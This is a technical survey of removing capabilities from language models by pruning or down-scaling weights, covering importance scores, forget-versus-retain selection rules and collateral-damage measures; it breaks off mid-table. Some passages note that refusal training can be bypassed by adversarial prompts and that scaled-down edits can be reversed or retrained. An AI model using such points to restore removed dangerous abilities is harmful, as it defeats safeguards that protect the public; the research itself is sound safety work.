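# Soft Down-Scaling and Hard Pruning for Removing Capabilities from Neural Networks

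## What it means to cut out or turn down part of a network

Removing a capability from a neural network means editing a trained network so that it can no longer do one particular thing, such as write abusive text or recognise a certain face, while keeping its other abilities intact. One simple way is hard pruning, which permanently sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero. Another is down-scaling (also called dampening or attenuation), which multiplies them by a factor between zero and one to reduce their effect. Both edits come from older work on shrinking networks, in which engineers looked for the parts that mattered least to any of the network's abilities. Removing a capability instead requires finding parts that matter a lot to that capability and little to everything else. Such parts may not be cleanly separate from the rest of the network, which is the source of most of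 the disagreement over how aggressively to cut.

### Weights, neurons and the feed-forward block

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, usually adds a second list called the biases, and often passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The entries of the matrix are called weights, and they stay fixed after training. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, so its value depends on the input.

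Language models today are mostly transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, write the feed-forward block as

$$f(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Here x is the list of numbers arriving at one position, W_in maps it to a wider hidden layer, σ is the non-linear function, and W_out maps the result back to the original width. The neurons are the hidden values, h = σ(W_in x + b_in). Llama models add a second input matrix whose output multiplies that of the first, but the hidden coordinates are still the neurons. Even a small model has many neurons. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) counts 8,192 in each of the 16 layers of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, or 131,072 in all.

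### Why anyone edits a finished model

The obvious way to get a model without some ability is to train one from scratch without the relevant data, but doing this for each deletion request would be too expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost 490 million dollars. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

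Such requests gave the field its start. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and engineers needed a way to honour it after a model had already trained on the data. They called the problem machine unlearning. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use its standard terms. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go. The retain set holds the rest of the training data, on which the model should still do well. (When the target is a skill, people usually pick a sample of ordinary text or tasks as the retain set, since the full training data is too large or not available.)

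"Unlearning" now covers two different goals, and only one of them is removing a capability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the other goal untraining, which means reaching the model that training without the forget set would have produced. That model may still get the forgotten examples right. For example, a model retrained without three of the millions of Python scripts in its corpus writes Python as well as the old one did. The paper uses "unlearning" for capability removal, which treats the forget set as a sample of a behaviour and aims for a model that was never trained on any instance of that behaviour. This goal is vaguer, because a handful of examples does not determine where the behaviour ends, and in practice nobody can list every instance of it in a web-scale corpus.

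There are reasons besides cost to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that developers have limited control over what enters through web-scale data or someone else's fine-tuning, that filtering out a dual-use subject also removes its harmless uses, and that adversarial prompts can get around training that only teaches a model to refuse. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself, but *ConceptGuard* adds that current methods may only obscure it, and therefore treats unlearning as a candidate solution.

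### Scaling a neuron and scaling its weights

A weight or neuron can be multiplied by a number β, where β = 1 leaves it unchanged and β = 0 removes it. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky gave every unit a multiplier of this kind, which they called "attentional strength." They used it to estimate what would happen if they removed the unit, and never set it between 0 and 1.

Turning down a neuron is the same edit as turning down its output weights. Multiplying W_out by h multiplies each column of W_out by the matching neuron's value and adds up the results, so neuron j contributes $h_j$ times column j. Scaling the neuron by β changes its contribution to $(\beta h_j)$ times column j, which equals $h_j$ times column j scaled by β. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this to write their edits permanently into the weights, so the edited model runs exactly as fast as the original.

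*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) scales the neuron one step earlier, before the non-linearity, by multiplying row j of the incoming matrix and entry j of the bias by β. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, scaling before the non-linearity gives the same result as scaling after it. With smoother functions such as GELU, the results differ somewhat for β between 0 and 1, but they agree at β = 0 because these functions map zero to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots delete a neuron by zeroing its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, which is more than is necessary.

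So hard pruning and down-scaling are the same operation with different values of β. Zero-ablation is also a case of this operation. Researchers set a component's output to zero while the model runs, usually to find out what the component does.

All of these edits push a neuron towards zero, which assumes that zero means "off". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. A neuron that normally sits near 3 works partly as a constant, and later layers have adapted to that constant. Halving it removes about 1.5 on every input, including inputs that don't involve the target behaviour. The popular alternative is to replace the neuron's output with its average over some reference inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots defend zero on empirical grounds. They find that the values of feed-forward neurons cluster sharply around zero, so zero is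 the resting state for most of these neurons. They see the same spike in most attention neurons, but not all.

### The argument for turning down

Take a single weight w and scale it by β. The weight changes by −(1−β)w. Write s = 1−β for the strength of the edit, so that s = 0 does nothing and s = 1 removes the weight. For a small change, the standard second-order expansion of any smooth loss L gives

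$$\Delta L \approx -s\,g\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,h\,w^2$$

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w and h is its curvature. The first term grows in proportion to s and the second in proportion to s squared. At small s the first term dominates, unless g happens to be zero.

On the retain set, g should be near zero because training stops close to a minimum, where the slope is zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this to drop the slope term and score each weight by ½hw², the predicted increase in loss from deleting it. They noted in passing that weights could be decreased instead of zeroed. Under the same formula, decreasing a weight by a fraction s raises the loss by s² times as much as deleting it.

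The loss on the target needs a non-zero slope, but the model was trained on the forget set too, so the loss might be flat there as well. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) starts from an identity that partly resolves this concern. At a minimum of the total loss, the summed slopes from the forget data and the retain data cancel exactly. If the forget set makes up one per cent of the data, the average retain example then has a slope about a hundredth the size of the average forget example's, in the opposite direction. This allows a steep slope on the forget set but does not guarantee one, because in a network large enough to fit everything, the loss can be flat on both sets. The effect on the target would then also grow with s squared, and a soft edit would have no advantage.

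Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring other quantities. For the behavior they want to change, they measure the log-probability of particular words in the model's answers, such as the opening of a refusal. There is no reason to expect this to be at a maximum or minimum. For side effects, they measure the KL divergence on general text, which is how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. This divergence is zero at β = 1 and never negative, so its slope there is exactly zero regardless of how well training converged.

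Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's output, shows a similar pattern. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that, at least while the vector is small, the wanted behaviour increases linearly with the vector's size and helpfulness falls quadratically. Their experiments match both predictions. The proof assumes that the side effects on unrelated questions behave like random noise, and does not rely on the model being at a minimum of the loss.

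Suppose the effect on the target is proportional to s, the damage is proportional to s², and both equal 1 when a single unit (a weight or a neuron) is zeroed.

| Edit | Effect on the target | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Halve one unit | ½ | ¼ |
| Halve two equal units | 1 | ½ |
| Reduce four equal units by a quarter each | 1 | ¼ |

Halving one unit gives half the effect of zeroing it and a quarter of the damage. Halving two equal units gives the whole effect with half the damage, and spreading the edit evenly over n equal units reduces the damage to 1/n of that from zeroing one. This advantage requires more than one unit that carries the behaviour. If only one unit carries it and all of the behaviour has to be removed, no setting is better than β = 0.

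### Where the arithmetic can fail

The table relies on the assumptions that changes are small, units do not interact, and the retain slope is close to zero. The experiments in the following sections challenge all three assumptions.

Zeroing a weight changes it by its full value, and halving it is also a large change. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the expansion requires the curvature to stay constant along the whole path from the old value to the new one. Le Cun and colleagues tested their prediction on a network of 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. Predicted and actual loss agreed until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30 per cent, and then diverged. However, they were deleting the parameters with the lowest scores, whereas capability removal targets parts that affect what the network does.

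In large language models, the loss of performance may not follow a parabola. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models in random directions and tracked their benchmark scores. The scores stayed unchanged up to a certain distance and then collapsed, while measures based on the probability of the right answer changed smoothly. Judged by benchmark scores, halving a neuron's output has no advantage over zeroing it if zeroing stays within the flat region, but it prevents nearly all the damage if zeroing leaves that region and halving does not. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction, and a short step along it ruined every ability they tested. Removing neurons chosen for their function does not move the weights in a random direction, and it is hard to predict how close that direction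 is to the worst one.

The weakest point is probably that adding up separate damages ignores interaction between units, which the cross terms in the expansion represent. Le Cun and colleagues openly assumed these terms could be ignored because the full matrix of second derivatives was too large to compute. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that the inventors of a rival method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, called this a strong assumption. It matters a good deal in the two-unit example. Let c be the cross term as a fraction of each unit's own curvature. Halving both units then does (1 + c)/2 of the damage of zeroing one. With c = 0, this is the half in the table. If the units are near-duplicates on the retain set, c is close to 1 and halving both does about as much damage as zeroing one.

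Real models can behave worse than any such formula predicts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a set of four neurons. Masking up to three of them did mild harm, but masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by five to six orders of magnitude. Because parts interact, pruning one may also remove less of the target behaviour than its separate score suggests. Pochinkov and Schoots mention earlier findings that when researchers prune one part of a model, a "backup" part can take over its task.

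*The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which applies the same expansion to language models, notes that the retain slope, the first-order term, may not vanish in practice and adds corrections for it. Spreading the cuts does not reduce any linear part of the damage, since two half-cuts do as much linear damage as one whole cut. A slope of zero can also mislead. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network in which one unit handled a rule covering fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and another handled the single exception. When they scored the units by the slope of the usual squared error, the rule unit got 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, which is the wrong order. The squared error flattens as the output nears its target, so the unit that did its job best looked dispensable. With an error measure that does not flatten, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. A flat slope at β = 1 means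 that the first small reduction does little damage, but it is a poor guide to the damage done by the last step to zero.

### The argument for zero

The main objection to down-scaling is that it leaves the original information in the network, whereas setting a weight to zero erases its value. A weight multiplied by 0.5 keeps its sign and can be restored by multiplying it by 2. If the same β applies to a whole row or column, the pattern of weights within it also survives. Anyone who can edit the model can reverse the change, and further training on the right examples might reverse it by accident.

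Suau and colleagues consider the same property an advantage. They want the neurons they target to "pass some signal" because those neurons also carry context that the rest of the model uses. Whether the property helps or hurts depends on the purpose of the edit. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers and wants less abusive output can accept a weakened ability, as long as users cannot get at the weights. Weakening is not enough for a developer who publishes the weights of a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

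Setting part of a network to zero also doesn't prove that a capability is gone. Other copies of it may exist elsewhere in the network, or enough supporting knowledge may remain for a little training to rebuild it. Pruning the wrong parts can leave more of the capability behind than scaling down all the right ones.

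## Scores that say which weights general ability depends on

Both deleting weights and scaling them down require choosing which weights to change. Large language models have billions of weights, too many to test one at a time, so researchers rank them with an importance score, which estimates how much the model's output or loss depends on each weight. Most of these scores come from compression, where engineers delete the lowest-scoring weights. To remove a capability, researchers commonly compute a score on two sets of text and compare the results.

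### Five scores for a single weight

| Score | Formula | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | Only the weights |
| Wanda | $\lvert w\rvert\cdot\lVert x\rVert$ | A forward pass over sample text |
| Weight times gradient (SNIP) | $\lvert w\,g\rvert$ | A forward and a backward pass |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2$ | Second derivatives of the loss |
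| Diagonal Fisher information | average of $g^2$ | A separate gradient for each example |

‖x‖ is the activation norm, the square root of the summed squares of the weight's input values over the sample. As before, g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature. The same rankings work for both deletion and down-scaling, because using one β for all the chosen weights multiplies every predicted effect by the same factor.

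Magnitude pruning takes almost no compute and needs no data, but it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply. A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* to fix this. They cite earlier work showing that once language models reach about six billion parameters, a few hidden channels carry values around 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing these channels badly damages the model.

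Wanda's formula follows from how a layer works. Output i is the sum over input channels j of $W_{ij}x_j$, so deleting $W_{ij}$ changes the output by $-W_{ij}x_j$ on each token. Squaring this change, adding it up over all tokens and taking the root gives

$$S_{ij} = \lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

For a single deletion, then, the score is exactly the size of the change in that layer's output. Take a row of four weights:

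| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Activation norm | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Magnitude score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wanda score | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

To prune half the row, magnitude pruning drops the second and third weights, while Wanda drops the first and second. If the input channels are uncorrelated, the squared errors add, so the total squared error is 4² + 8² = 80 for magnitude pruning and 3² + 4² = 25 for Wanda.

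If the channels are correlated, Wanda's estimate can be far off. If the second input is always twice the first, the two weights Wanda drops together contribute 3x − 4x = −x, and deleting both adds a squared error of only 1. If the second input is always minus twice the first, they contribute 7x, and deleting both adds a squared error of 49. Wanda's estimate is 25 in both cases. This is a small example of the interaction between units described in the previous section.

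### Scores that follow the loss

Wanda's score also doesn't account for how later layers use an output, and they may barely use even a large one. The gradient does account for this. On one token, the slope of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the slope with respect to output i. Multiplying by the weight gives $\delta_i W_{ij}x_j$, which is the contribution Wanda measures times the sensitivity of the loss to that output.

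Lee, Ajanthan and Torr introduced this kind of score in 2019 with SNIP, a method for pruning networks before training. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it to removal by computing |w·g| on the forget set. It scores a whole neuron by averaging the scores of that neuron's highest-scoring weights. Computing these scores requires a backward pass, which for a large model takes much more memory than a forward pass.

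The product w·g is the first-order term of the loss expansion, so near a minimum it is close to zero even for weights the model needs. Averaging over examples can also hide a weight's importance. If the gradient is +2 on one example and −2 on another, the average and the score are both zero, although changing the weight would affect the loss on both examples.

Optimal Brain Damage instead uses the second-order term, ½hw², and leaves out the cross terms. With them, the matrix of second derivatives for a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sun and colleagues point out that Wanda is close to the same method with a different objective. If the loss is the squared error in one layer's own output, the curvature h for $W_{ij}$ is $2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, and ½hw² becomes the square of the Wanda score. Wanda therefore needs very little computation to get the curvature,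 but it uses the error in a layer's output rather than the final loss.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, the rival method that keeps the cross terms, scores a weight by $w^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$, where H is that full matrix and q is the weight's position in it. It also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. SparseGPT, a widely used pruning method, does a version of this one layer at a time. Sun and colleagues found that computing its scores for LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, took 203 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for Wanda. The adjustment is useful for compression because it is designed to keep each layer's output unchanged on the sample text. When the goal is to remove a capability, though, if that text contains the target behaviour, the adjustment will tend to restore what the deletion took out.

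The diagonal Fisher information squares the gradient before averaging:

$$F = \text{average of}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

In the example with slopes of +2 and −2, squaring before averaging gives 4 instead of zero. For a small change Δw, the KL divergence between the original and edited models is about ½F(Δw)², so ½Fw² roughly predicts the divergence from deleting the weight. Strictly, this approximation requires computing F with answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. If training labels are used instead, F becomes small for a model that fits its data very well, because its gradients are small everywhere.

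F measures sensitivity per unit of change and leaves out the size of the weight. Judged by F alone, a weight of 0.01 with F = 4 looks more important than a weight of 1 with F = 1, yet the predicted damage is 0.0002 from deleting the first and 0.5 from deleting the second. F is also slower to compute than an ordinary averaged gradient, because the gradient must be squared separately for each example. Like Optimal Brain Damage, the diagonal version ignores interactions between weights. Selective Synaptic Dampening, covered in a later section, compares F on the forget data with F on the training data.

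### How much the choice of score matters

In their original comparison, Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, using 128 sequences of web text as calibration data. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning and to 7.26 with Wanda. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 per cent to 46.9 per cent with magnitude pruning and to 54.2 per cent with Wanda. The gap was smaller in the 65-billion-parameter version, where perplexity rose from 3.56 to 5.90 with magnitude pruning and to 4.57 with Wanda.

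Much of that gap depends on which weights are ranked against each other. The magnitude baseline ranked all the weights in a layer together, while Wanda ranked the weights feeding each output separately. With whole-layer ranking for both, perplexity was 17.29 for magnitude pruning and 7.95 for Wanda. When Sun and colleagues instead ranked the weights on each input channel separately, magnitude pruning reached 8.86. The two scores then pick identical weights, because every weight in a group has the same activation norm. Removing an equal share of weights from each input channel therefore recovers most of Wanda's advantage, presumably because it stops magnitude pruning from stripping the few channels with very large values.

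More recent models show the same order at higher sparsity. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted 60 per cent of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Across general, commonsense, code and maths tests, the model kept on average 9.5 per cent of its original scores after magnitude pruning, 34.0 per cent after Wanda and 40.0 per cent after SparseGPT.

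Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether large weights are the important ones by deleting weights one at a time and ranking them by the accuracy lost. (Their "neurons" are single weights.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the top tenth of this ranking shared only slightly more than 25 per cent of its weights with the top tenth by size. Two unrelated rankings would share 10 per cent, so size predicts importance only weakly. The real overlap may be higher, because deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by about as much as noise does. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their ranking unreliable for the larger networks.

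They also deleted each tenth of the size ranking as a block, held it at zero and retrained the network for 20 epochs. Two ResNets, which are standard image classifiers, recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. After that deletion, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 10 per cent, which is chance, according to the results section, although the abstract gives a milder loss of 10 to 20 per cent. Tests on finer bands within the largest tenth traced the lasting damage almost entirely to a band around the top 0.1 per cent. A classifier at chance has lost every class, so general ability depends on these weights, and they are a poor target for making the removal of a single capability permanent.

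Another option is to measure the effect directly by zero-ablation instead of using a formula. This is too slow for single weights but feasible for attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 of them. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), Sheth, Lin and colleagues zeroed each head in turn and recorded how much the loss rose on a few hundred reasoning problems. They converted each head's result to a factor between 1 and 10, multiplied each weight's magnitude by the factor for its head, and deleted the weights with the lowest scores.

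| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Weights deleted | Wanda | Head ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge), % correct | 20% | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 10% | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 20% | 72.1 | 65.4 |
| Yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA), % correct | 50% | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| Perplexity | 50% | 55.6 | 428.2 |

Head ablation did best in most of the comparisons at 10 and 20 per cent. At 50 per cent it made Llama-3 collapse, but on Mistral-7B it beat Wanda on all three reasoning tests with only slightly worse perplexity. Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feed-forward weights. These have no heads, so each feed-forward block was given the average factor of the attention heads in its layer, which doesn't distinguish between individual neurons.

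Some of these numbers look noisy. With Wanda, Llama-3 did better at school maths after losing 20 per cent of its weights than after losing 10 per cent, and Mistral's science score fell from 55.2 to 34.0 at 10 per cent but was 44.7 at 50 per cent. Wanda's perplexity of 55.6 is also oddly high, about nine times the original model's. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned the same model to the same sparsity with Wanda, and English perplexity rose only from 10.2 to 16.5. They calibrated and tested on ordinary web text, so the use of reasoning problems for calibration here may explain part of the difference. The large wins on Llama-3 still support measuring effects directly, but they probably overstate the advantage.

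### Comparing two sets of data

Weights have to be chosen for removal using scores from both the forget set and the retain set. Large weights that act on large inputs score high on almost any text, and general ability relies on them. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected weights by a Wanda-like score from one set of prompts alone, and perplexity rose by a factor of between 2 and 600,000. The scores from the two sets can be combined in several ways.

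One is a ratio. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) scores each weight by

$$\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\frac{n^F_j}{n^R_j+\epsilon}$$

where $n^F_j$ and $n^R_j$ are the activation norms of input channel j on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's magnitude appears once, because in a plain ratio of two Wanda scores it would cancel and every weight on a channel would tie. The paper uses the score to examine edits that other unlearning methods have made, but it would work equally well for choosing weights. Its main hazard is a channel that is nearly silent on both sets, where the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large.

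Set difference selects the weights that rank near the top on the forget set, excluding any that also rank near the top on the retain set. MathNeuro and CreativityNeuro, two earlier methods for editing mathematical and creative abilities, select weights this way. The rule is cautious, but it discards most of the information in the scores. For example, it selects a weight that ranks just above the cutoff on the forget set and just below it on the retain set, even though the two rankings are nearly the same.

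Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose a graded contrast, which keeps the size of the difference:

$$s_{ij} = \lvert W_{ij}\rvert\left(v\,n^F_j-(1-v)\,n^R_j\right),\qquad v=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The score is positive only if the channel's norm on the forget set is more than 1/r times its norm on the retain set. The main experiment used r = 0.37, so the norm on the forget set had to be more than about 2.7 times the norm on the retain set.

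The rules can disagree sharply. Keep the row from before, treat its activation norms as coming from the retain set, and add norms for a forget set:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Retain norm | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Forget norm | 2 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Wanda score, retain | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Wanda score, forget | 6 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Ratio score | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
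| Graded contrast, r = 0.37 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 5.0 | −5.8 |

Set difference with a cutoff of two selects the first weight. It excludes the third, which has by far the highest forget score, because that weight is also in the top two on the retain set. The first weight also has the highest ratio, by a small margin, so only the graded contrast selects the third.

The better choice depends on β. Deleting the first weight changes the output by 6 on the forget set and 3 on the retain set. Deleting the third changes it by 40 and 8, which is more damage than many people would accept. But scaling the third weight by β = 0.85 changes the output by 6 on the forget set and only 1.2 on the retain set. A weight that general ability depends on heavily can therefore be a bad one to delete but the best one to scale down, and set difference rules out such weights from the start.

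In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested the two rules on five instruction-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters. They targeted obedience to instructions to lie, which is more a behaviour than a capability. The forget set consisted of prompts requesting false answers to simple questions, and the retain set of prompts requesting true answers to the same questions. They edited 4 per cent of the weights in each matrix, with values of β from 0.75 down to −0.25. A negative β goes beyond deletion by reversing a weight's sign. They used validation data to choose the strength of the edit and required perplexity to stay within 1.15 times the original.

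On a test of instructed deception, the unedited models answered honestly 63.0 per cent of the time. Set difference raised this to 76.6 per cent and the graded contrast to 84.9 per cent. In a separate comparison that gave both rules the same prompts, strengths and checks, the graded contrast led by an average of 13.6 points across four models. Of the weights that either rule picked, at most 4 per cent were common to both. When set difference used norms pooled over all tokens, it trailed the graded contrast by 0.4 to 15.3 points, depending on the model, and the gap was clearly above zero on only three of the five models.

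Their other experiments suggest that the threshold matters more than the subtraction. Using a ratio of norms instead of a difference, while keeping the requirement of 2.7 times the activity, gave 85.5 per cent honest answers, against 85.0 for the original rule under the same grader. A standardised difference with no threshold gave 66.3 per cent, hardly better than no edit. Changing r from 0.37 to 0.2 or 0.6 lowered the result to 71.3 or 79.5 per cent respectively. Only 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of all weights passed the threshold, and editing those alone worked as well as editing the full 4 per cent. The rest of that 4 per cent were mostly close to zero already.

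The edit also lowered performance in ways that the perplexity limit did not detect. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, fell by 6.2 points on average.

### What the calibration data leaves out

All the scores except magnitude depend on the text used to compute them. The amount of text matters little for Wanda. Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 with 128 sequences and 7.66 with one. The content matters much more. Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT, using different calibration texts. With C4, a standard collection of web pages, the model kept 60.7 per cent of its general ability, 14.5 per cent of its maths ability and 0.4 per cent of its ability to write code. With maths problems, it kept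 52.2 per cent of its maths ability but 46.2 per cent of its general ability.

An equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and maths text did better than any single source. It kept 58.8 per cent overall, against 40.0 for C4. The benefit was much smaller with Wanda (37.8 against 34.0) and at lower sparsity. With 30 per cent of the weights removed, SparseGPT kept 97.9 per cent with the mixture and 93.3 with C4. Capability removal usually changes far fewer weights than that, so a poor sample should do less harm.

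The language of the calibration text also matters. Kurz and colleagues calibrated on seven languages and deleted half the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-23-8B, a model built for multilingual use. Calibrating in the target language gave the lowest perplexity. With Wanda, Llama's perplexity on Arabic was 30.1 after Arabic calibration and 44.5 after English. Task scores were less predictable. Across their comparisons, calibrating in the target language gave the best task score 58 per cent of the time for Llama and 46 per cent for Aya. On Spanish reading comprehension, for example, Llama's accuracy was 55.1 per cent after Spanish calibration, within a range from 47.8 per cent after Swahili to 57.3 per cent after German. The researchers suggest that calibrating in a language protects the features specific to it, while knowledge and reasoning depend on features that the choice of language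 hardly affects.

These results reflect the more general problem that activation norms differ between the calibration text and the text a model processes later. In *D2Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found large activation shifts between C4 and a commonsense test in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-7B. They added terms to the score to correct for this, assuming that activations shift in proportion to their original size. On Llama-3-8B, the correction lowered Wanda's perplexity from 9.06 to 8.92 at 50 per cent sparsity, and from 2,246 to 1,414 at 80 per cent. The first gain is slight, and the model is still unusable at 80 per cent. A uniform correction like this cannot help much if the problem is that the calibration text contains no code.

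Gaps in the retain set are probably more dangerous in removal than in compression. A compression score only fails to protect an ability that is missing from the sample. A ratio or contrast rule selects channels that are active on the forget set and quiet on the retain set, so it will tend to select a channel that serves both the target and a harmless ability that nobody sampled. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues saw something like this with retain prompts that asked only for true answers and included no legitimate fiction. On four models, the edit reduced compliance with harmless requests for fiction, role-play and counterfactuals by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the false statement the user had asked for.

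## Measuring what else the model lost

As the edit against lying showed, a model can stay within a perplexity limit and still lose other abilities. Every common measure of collateral damage misses something, so a claim that an edit did no harm depends on what the researchers measured and how many test questions they used.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity is easy to measure and sensitive, because ordinary text supplies thousands of tokens and even small changes in their probabilities affect it. But it averages over all of them. Suppose an edit makes the right token seven times less likely on the 2 per cent of tokens that involve arithmetic, and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by about 0.04 and perplexity by about 4 per cent, which looks harmless. If the test text contains no arithmetic, perplexity does not change at all. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports this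 mismatch in compressed language models for finance. Numerical question answering lost more than classification under every compression method, and perplexity did not reliably show the difference.

In perplexity, a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. This can't happen with KL divergence because it is never negative, which is one reason to use it as a constraint when choosing an edit. However, KL divergence doesn't take the right answer into account, so it counts improvements and harm alike. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares magnitude pruning and Wanda on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. On school maths problems, both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original model, but accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose 4.8 points with Wanda.

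KL values are also hard to compare across texts. Felicio measured the flip rate, which is how often the most likely next token changed, in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. When two copies of the same model were tested on the same text, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had the higher flip rate in only 0.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 10.8 per cent across different models and texts.

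Felicio's main result also weakens the argument for scaling neurons down instead of removing them. Up to a KL divergence of about 0.25, the flip rate grows roughly as the square root of KL. KL grows with the square of the edit's strength s, so flips grow roughly in proportion to s. Compared with removing a neuron, halving its output would therefore cut KL to a quarter but the number of changed tokens only to a half. Spreading an edit over four equal, non-interacting units would give the same reductions. Soft edits thus have a smaller advantage when measured by flips. Felicio did not test scaled neurons, though the relation held across nine unrelated kinds of change, including random noise in the weights.

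### Choosing an answer and producing one

Most benchmarks of general ability are multiple-choice. The tester usually computes the probability of each option and takes the highest, so the model never has to write an answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested how much damage this hides by asking the same questions in different formats. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy each format could lose. The drop was 0.21 when the model had to write its answer and 0.05 when it only had to score four options. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still picked the right option from a list.

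The gap varied widely by language. Of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still select the correct answer but no longer write it for 12 per cent in English and 39 per cent in Swahili. In smaller Qwen models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy, so multiple-choice tests hide less of the loss in those models.

Longer answers are even more fragile. If a solution takes 50 steps and an edit adds a 2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each, only about 36 per cent of the solutions that used to work will still work. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones are not, but it roughly explains why maths performance drops early. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which models kept over 80 per cent of their classification accuracy after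 losing 20 to 25 per cent of their layers. This resilience did not consistently extend to school maths.

Generation tasks have the opposite weakness. They require a strict output format, so a model that can still solve the problem may score zero because it can no longer close a bracket.

### Subtracting what guessing would score

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, ran both kinds of test on four small models after deleting whole layers. They chose the layers that changed their input least. The table gives retention, which is the pruned model's score divided by the original's. The "corrected" columns subtract the score expected from guessing.

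| Model | Layers deleted | Function calling | Maths | Knowledge | Knowledge, corrected | Safety | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
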